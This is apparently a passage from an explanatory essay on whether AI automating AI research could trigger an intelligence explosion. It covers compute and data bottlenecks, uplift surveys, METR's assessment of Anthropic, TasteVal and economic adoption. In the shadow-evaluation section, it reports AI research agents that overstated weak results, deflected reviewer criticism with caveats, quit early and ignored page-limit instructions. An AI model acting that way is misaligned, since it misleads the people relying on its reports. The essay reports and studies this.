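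A slowdown of this size matters because an explosion driven by software would have a nearly fixed stock of chips. Davidson's later essay for Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), accepts that if algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimated returns to research should also be halved, and that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Four of the five software estimates in the previous section were above 1, but only the one for satisfiability solvers would remain above 1 after halving.

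The evidence for such a large correction is limited. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million adjustable weights to training runs about a hundred thousand times larger than any they ran. Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, criticises this extrapolation in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He also points out that AI models improved a great deal in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone cannot easily explain. He still finds the general argument persuasive, and now thinks an explosion is less likely because of it.

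Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but any quality above the level of compute is wasted. A company with 10 units of compute could raise capability from 10 to 100 by raising quality from 1 to 10. Raising quality further to 1,000 would add nothing until the company got more chips. In this case, automated researchers could produce much better algorithms that nobody had the hardware to use.

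They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same data. Companies knew that they would soon have more computing power, so they had good reason to focus on algorithms that work well at large scale. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might start to find improvements that suit a fixed supply. The field's history doesn't show which explanation is right, because no leading company has had to go long without more chips.

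The *Notes* also raise the possibility that more computing power will bring whole groups of new algorithms within reach. If an explosion begins when companies own far more chips, there could be much more to discover. Past rates of progress are therefore a poor guide, and could be either too high or too low.

### Better data, and where it comes from

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data instead, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers trained early language models on barely sorted text from the web, but they now filter their data heavily and generate much of it to teach particular skills. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

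Ho uses DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, as an example of what data can do. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability and used about 3 percent of the computing power for training. However, someone had to train the larger model first. Learning from an existing model reduces the computing power needed to catch up, but it doesn't by itself show how to build something better than the best existing model.

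In an experiment published as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* in September 2026, Patel and Han found that better public data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, while better network designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. But these were small training runs, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large ones. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Many design improvements also exist mainly to stop huge training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

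If data is the main source of progress, fixed computing power limits research less, because researchers can improve data without buying chips. But filtering stops helping once the bad text is gone, and most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages.

Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, is the obvious way round a shortage of data. It works well where a computer can check the answers. An AI system can write thousands of mathematical problems, attempt them, and keep the solutions that pass the check. It can also practise in simulated environments, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

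Most skills do not have such a check. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the news site Transformer, includes an interview with Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments that AI developers use to train models. He says the work depends on scarce human experts, and warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". For instance, to train models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few of them.

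Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research itself depends on experience that nobody has written down, such as how to choose a promising line of work or run a huge computing cluster. Companies could record their staff at work, but Reed expects that they would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the material would take longer still. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

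Davidson's 2026 essay is the most thorough reply. He agrees that a lack of data could delay automating AI research, but doubts it would stop an explosion afterwards. The efficiency gains that drive an explosion consist of doing more with the same data, and researchers can reuse one collection of text in any number of experiments. They could also look for learning methods that need far fewer examples. People show that such methods are possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

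He does expect two delays. The first concerns data. Developers have so far improved their data mostly by drawing on human experts and on things people have made, such as complex software. Once AI surpasses the best people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. The second delay will come with new inventions, such as a replacement for the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of human explanations and programs, not just from the original paper. No such material will exist for a replacement that AI invents, so AI systems may at first be worse at research with the new method than with the old one.

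Davidson argues that these handicaps would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, they might take 18, 9 and 4.5 instead. He would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the explosion. This reasoning assumes that the handicap stays constant, but producing data may get harder with each step beyond human level, and nobody has enough experience above that level to know. A doubling would also affect whether the takeoff counts as hard, because it could turn a one-year rise into a two-year one.

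### Chips, power and money

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Training compute for notable models has grown even faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the largest training runs would use a growing share of the world's chips.

Limited chip-making capacity could slow the growth of AI computing power. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips used roughly 15 percent of this capacity in May 2025. AI chip production could then grow less than sevenfold, or not quite three doublings, before it used all existing capacity. Better chip designs would get more computing power from the same capacity, and new factories would add capacity. Redwood Research estimated that growth in computing power might slow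 by around 2029, either because of this limit or because investors stop paying for more, and that AI progress might slow two or three years later.

Chip factories and large power plants take years to build. If AI found a much better chip design at the start of a one-year takeoff, few of the new chips would be running by the end. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opponents helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years.

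Money is another limit. Investors fund most of AI companies' spending, expecting later profits, and revenue across the industry has grown about threefold a year. Basil Halperin, an economist working with Cunningham, describes the danger as running out of GDP, meaning that the economy may not grow fast enough to fund ever larger investments. For example, spending that starts at 1 percent of a country's output and doubles every year would exceed its entire output within seven years, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

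Training also takes time. If rounds of improvement cannot get shorter, growth can still be fast but cannot reach a singularity, as explained earlier in the mathematics of generation time. Developers can use a gain in efficiency to shorten a training run, but that leaves less of the gain for improving the model. If a new algorithm doubles efficiency, for example, a company can train a model as good as the last one in six weeks instead of three months, or use the full three months to train a better one.

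These limits do not directly rule out an explosion driven by software, which by definition needs no new chips. But they mean that if such an explosion ran short of computing power, new hardware could not make up the shortfall within a year. Timing also matters, because companies will have a large stock of chips and more on the way if AI automates research while supply is still growing quickly, but little more than their existing stock if growth has already slowed.

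### Getting more from the same chips

Proponents reply that researchers waste a great deal of experimental compute, and that better researchers could use it far more efficiently, for example by running smaller experiments. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a leading model from a test a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand of these tests with the compute needed for one full-size test.

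In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small tests makes research faster but does not change whether it accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. This may well happen, since human researchers have already learned a lot about how performance changes with scale. But some improvements show little benefit in small models, as the transformer's early results against the LSTM suggest, and small tests are likely to miss them.

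AI could also save compute by choosing experiments better. Researchers often run tests that turn out to be uninformative, contain a programming error or could have stopped after an hour. There is already some evidence for this from TasteVal, a set of research tasks from 2026, in which an AI model got more out of its experimental compute than human experts did. The savings are limited if some questions can only be settled by testing the answer at full scale.

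Proponents can also point to the existing stock of hardware. If AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the world has about eleven times as much as it had two years before. An experiment that once needed a whole data centre now needs a small part of one. This helps a lot if researchers can learn what they need at the scale of older models, but much less if useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

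Companies could also move chips from other uses to experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, moving all the chips used for final training runs would have allowed only about 11 percent more experiments. Moving the chips that serve customers might allow a larger increase, but those customers bring in revenue that helps pay for new chips.

So far, computing power has not held back AI-assisted research very visibly, and METR found no major bottleneck when it examined Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026. But computing power becomes a limit only once the other work is fast, and companies have kept adding chips. Ho thinks computing power will probably prevent the most extreme outcomes, though he still gives about a 15 percent chance to a hundred-thousandfold gain in software efficiency within a single year.

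## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Researchers estimate how much AI speeds up AI research from small experiments, surveys and records of how fast models improve, because no AI company can rerun a year of research without AI for comparison. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because AI has improved so quickly and partly because these methods measure different things.

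### Developers who were slower than they thought

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2 to 40 percent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

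So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it but felt like 80. Someone who misjudges their time by the same ratio will report working about 1.5 times as fast with AI even if it has no effect on their speed.

The slowdown soon went out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with tools from late 2025, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks where they expected it to help most out of the trial. Better AI therefore makes this kind of experiment harder to run. The finding that people misjudge their own speed has outlasted the slowdown, and it affects most of the later evidence.

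### Surveys, and why they overstate

Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to give up AI. METR surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It asked separately about speed and the value of the work, because the two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to draw thirty charts in an hour but need only two of them. METR also warns that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

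Anthropic's employees report a far larger uplift, meaning how much more they get done with AI than without it. It was about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview, and in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, users of the company's most capable unreleased model gave an average of about 12 times. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

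There are good reasons to discount these numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and an individual's gain differs from the company's. An average can also hide a wide spread. A LessWrong post by wunan reports that, for an earlier model, heavy users at Anthropic gave a median uplift of 2 times but a mean of more than 3, so a few very high answers must have pulled the mean up. METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its wording and its coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

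Misjudged speed explains only part of the problem. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, a reported uplift of 12 would still mean a true uplift of 8. More importantly, a person answering a quick poll may think mainly of the tasks where AI helps most. If those tasks took half the week before AI and now go 12 times faster, the whole week's work gets done only 1.8 times faster. Staff who work faster also still have to wait for their experiments to run.

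More output can also be worth less per piece. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much faster its researchers have become. If coding used to take half their time, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and analysis, output can at most double, as in the earlier example of instant coding. If output rises by much more than that, either AI has sped up the planning and analysis too, or the extra code matters less. Both are probably happening. A commenter on Kwa's post said they could test more product ideas for less money, but found good ones about as often as before.

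### Code, supervision and research decisions

The companies also publish figures that don't depend on how productive their staff feel. By Anthropic's count, AI was writing over 80 percent of its code by May 2026, so AI has become the normal way to write code there. This is little evidence of a speedup, because engineers might have written the same code almost as quickly. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, 26 percent in August 2026, is more informative because it also reflects how much human attention the work still needs. But it counts tasks that people chose to hand over, presumably starting with the easier ones.

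Choosing what to try next is a different skill, which researchers call taste. Anthropic compared the next steps its models proposed in real research sessions with those of its researchers. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposal half the time and Claude Mythos's 60 percent of the time. In these sessions, though, a person had already chosen the problem and done some of the work.

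The models do worse at judging whole projects. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 percent at its highest effort setting and 48 percent at its lowest, while guessing would score about 50 percent. Before they discussed their ratings, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so the benchmark may partly measure shared opinion, and neither comparison shows which ideas would have worked.

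### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR took another approach and examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from August 12 to October 29 by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal estimates of algorithmic progress, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its AI models for the work.

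Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October.

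METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees told METR that AI still helps mainly by assisting human researchers, though there are some signs that the work AI does entirely by itself will soon matter more.

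METR had not expected this result. Since ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, it thought a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else, such as research labour. It looked for signs that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, and found none. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this finding.

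### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Some of the doubts are about statistics. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the 1.9 figure can be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4.

METR has two possible explanations for this lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's own figures may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too big. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, so the wider comparison could be misleading. The published evidence is not enough to choose between the first explanation, which favours the sceptics, and the second, which favours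 the higher figure.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or made a single jump. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models. If so, scores could rise sharply once and then keep rising at their old pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that the newer internal models rule it out because progress stayed fast afterward. That seems right, but the models cover only a few months.

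AECI also mainly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies can train for such tasks directly, so their models may improve faster on them than on real work. METR lists this as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes lagged behind the models' effects on real work.

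### How much help a doubling would take

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, asks how much faster the researchers would have to work for progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

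Those algorithms come from labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so nine times as much labour makes algorithms improve three times as fast. This gives a range of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises it to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The next table applies the same arithmetic to several levels of uplift, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

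| Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the two agree only if labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for only a third of research effort, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take 27 times as much labour. Under Cotra's assumptions, METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would need an uplift of only about 3, which is less than staff reported for Mythos Preview.

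Still, the arithmetic shows how a twelvefold uplift and a twofold acceleration could both be true. It also suggests that even a modest acceleration would require AI to help researchers a great deal. If AI caused 80 percent of the measured 1.9-fold acceleration, it would have to make researchers about six times as fast.

### Anthropic's threshold

A doubling matters to Anthropic because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI automating the research is plausibly the cause.

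In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) describes a less definite private version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

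In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic already had. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

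In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence than a measured doubling would be, although the company has data that outsiders lack. Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each further ECI point to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

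### TasteVal: research with a score

Controlled experiments can show which parts of research AI already does well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. It uses eight new problems typical of AI research, such as selecting training data, training a language model from scratch and making a model resist harmful prompts.

To keep programming skill from affecting the result, they divided the work. The researcher being tested, either a person or a model, chose the experiments and described them in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours over at most five days. After each completed experiment, the researcher could see a score that closely matched the final test.

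Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem after being paid to read up on the subject, and the best human attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. That is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the results varied greatly across only eight problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

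Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. These rates may differ because progress on a problem slows over time. If an expert spends the last 20 hours making small gains, a model that is only slightly better can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

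Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they went beyond published methods. Most adjusted or combined existing methods, some substantially changed one, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent anything new either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to expect an invention, so the result doesn't show that people are more original. The best experts were more careful than Claude Fable 5.1, however. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

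In one variation, which bears on whether thinking can replace experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model began to predict results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early, which are sensible ways to save computing power.

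### Shadow evaluations: research without one

Many research problems have no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that most demonstrations of automated research avoid this difficulty by giving AI a predefined score to raise. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, but conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

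Kirgis and colleagues instead found two groups of researchers who had written but not yet published papers for NeurIPS, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, chips for experiments and internet access. The researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

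The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' records show that both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems for reviews, which raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers and carrying on. Dozens of rounds of review never produced a favourable one, yet both agents finished early with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They also ignored instructions about page limits, so neither paper met the conference's technical requirements.

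Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model. The evaluation dates from August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

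Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers written by AI agents. They rated the papers high for correctness but lower for novelty, and mostly judged them good enough for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference. AI reviewers have their own biases, so these ratings are a rough guide to what experts would think.

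### Why the same model can do well and badly

The use of newer models can't fully explain why results differed between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8, which powered the agents behind both rejected papers, also took the TasteVal test and was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. It was therefore close to expert level on TasteVal but far below it in the shadow evaluations.

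In TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem, checked that it was solvable and decided how to measure success. A bad idea produced a bad score soon after the experiment finished, which showed when to try something else. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question, whether its dataset was good enough and when the work was finished. It had no score to show that it was on the wrong track or, when reviewers pointed this out, which change would help.

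Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this explanation. On four of their problems, they removed the scores and told the models only in general terms what the final test would measure. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Even without scores, the models were given a clearly defined problem, while the agents writing papers had to define their problems largely for themselves.

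Research at AI companies includes both kinds of work. Making a model predict text better or run faster resembles TasteVal, while deciding which new approach deserves a year of effort is closer to a shadow evaluation. AI can speed up the first kind of work a great deal without being able to run a research programme, as long as people do the second. This fits what Anthropic's employees told METR about using AI mainly as an assistant. It also means the remaining human work could become the slow step that Thorstad and Jones warned about, unless AI learns to do it too.

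## From better AI models to a faster economy

Suppose AI learns to choose research problems as well as solve them, and an intelligence explosion follows in the laboratories. The immediate result would be better algorithms. Medical care, manufacturing and the rest of the economy would speed up only if the new models were also good at those kinds of work, and if companies, hospitals and governments started using them for it.

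### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the loop can accelerate even if broad capabilities hardly improve.

For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, again in the next 6 and again in the next 3. If each doubling makes AI 8 percent more useful to a hospital, its usefulness there accelerates too. But if the first doubling adds 8 percent, the second 4 and the third 2, its usefulness to the hospital grows at a steady rate of about 8 percent a year, even as algorithmic efficiency accelerates towards a singularity.

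In this example, r is 2 in the simple growth equation, far above the threshold of 1. For broad capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues add a "superelasticity" to r, which measures how the benefit of further efficiency gains changes as efficiency rises. Here the benefit halves each time efficiency doubles, so the superelasticity is −1 and the total is exactly 1, which means steady growth. If the benefit shrank any faster, broad progress would slow down even during an explosion in algorithms.

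Cunningham and colleagues find such a split plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. Making models bigger might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, while a shortage of data limits it in other practical work. A narrow acceleration would probably also include mathematics and much of programming, where computers can check the results, so its economic effects would be real but very uneven.

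The Harvard economist Jason Furman makes a related point about demand in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026). He asks whether AI companies are building something like a car whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. Most drivers would never notice the increase, but racing drivers would care, just as people in cybersecurity and some kinds of research would care about better AI models. The comparison fits jobs that today's models already do well better than jobs they can't do at all, where a better model could make a great difference.

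### Whether skill at research carries over

In November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Robin Hanson returned to a main point of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. On Overcoming Bias, he asked whether an AI system that is superhuman in a few fields could easily learn the rest, or whether developers would have to work on each field separately.

Hanson compares the AI industry to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and sells their advice to the world. The country would not get rich, because world demand for mathematical advice is small and the skill doesn't help enough in other professions. He accepts that people who are very good at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well. But he bets that this is mostly because their brains are better at applying the large stock of methods everyone inherits, not because they have a few general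 tricks for learning. On that view, an AI system trained on mathematics and code would still lack most of what other jobs require, and even an explosion in those two fields would take decades to spread through the economy.

Some of Hanson's supporting evidence is weak. He says AI companies' revenue has levelled off, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that it grew extremely fast up to the middle of the year. He also expects large productivity gains in coding to raise programmers' total pay, and sees no such rise. One reader replied that coding agents have been useful for only about a year, and that most employers have not yet planned their hiring around them.

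The opposing argument is that AI research includes research on learning itself. A system good enough at that research could look for methods that learn any job from a few examples, much as a new employee does. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration one of the best reasons to doubt broad acceleration, but they also describe how the first might lead to the second. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that needs very little data and keeps adjusting the model's weights while people use it. A model with that ability could learn bookkeeping or nursing on the job.

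This could happen even if Hanson is right about people, because language models have already learned much of what people have inherited in the way of methods from human writing. The transformer, which came from research on translation, is a precedent. But the evidence from current models supports Hanson. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to expert level on research problems with a score but failed badly on research questions without one, so its skill did not carry over even to a closely related task. It is still unknown whether a search guided by scores can find a method that works without them.

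### Invention, products and adoption

A model that could learn any job would still need someone to give it the job. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did so gradually. Their framework has four stages, each with its own speed:

1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
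3. People start using the products and learn which uses work.
4. Organisations, laws and professions change to suit the technology.

Narayanan applied this framework to recursive self-improvement in a July 2026 conference talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He expects the fourth stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software. His example is the electrification of factories, where owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts and gears, which helped little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, so owners could arrange the whole factory in the order of assembly. That change also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

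Narayanan thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. But he points out that "AI built its successor" could mean anything from automating a search through small design changes to replacing the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects the near-term version to improve things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, much more than creativity.

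He also argues that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate achievements, none of which implies another. New medicines, for example, need clinical trials that can involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. If an AI system designed a cure for cancer on the first day of a one-year takeoff, the trial would hardly have started by the end of that year. Conversely, he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as people slowly remove the obstacles to using them.

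One of those obstacles is reliability. An AI agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, because a company can give it only those. It is much less useful if it may fail at any task without warning. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, had answered the 2025 essay that summer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing software to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Good AI tools for detecting sepsis still did not exist, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.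 The group also argues that an AI system people can talk to like a colleague needs much less reorganisation than an electric motor did.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that only three groups of users matter at first: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies use their newest models immediately and face little regulation, so slow adoption in hospitals would not delay an intelligence explosion inside those companies. A superintelligent system could then help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group also argues that gradual progress can still be steep, like the side of Mount Everest.

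Both sides have a good case because they are mostly describing different things. Narayanan's factory example shows why national output might take decades to change. It is little reassurance about a company or an army that suddenly has far better AI than anyone else, which could be dangerous long before it affected GDP. But individual use of AI, such as a doctor asking a chatbot for a second opinion, does not reorganise a hospital. The claim that superintelligence would remove the obstacles in its way also assumes that the explosion has already produced a system that is good at politics as well as algorithms, which Hanson doubts.

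### Coding output and shipped software

Programming is the best early test of how far gains in one task carry through to the final product, because programmers adopted AI first and keep detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

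| Measure | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work between the stages. Somebody has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, so extra code does little to make up for missing review. Narayanan gives a similar explanation, estimating that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish projects 1.5 times as fast, which is not far from the measured rise in releases.

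The extra software has not attracted many extra users either. More new apps were released in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not rise. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones.

Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they started a busy period, although Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They could not measure quality directly, and they did not cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes the code that AI companies write for research.

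### Firms, productivity and GDP

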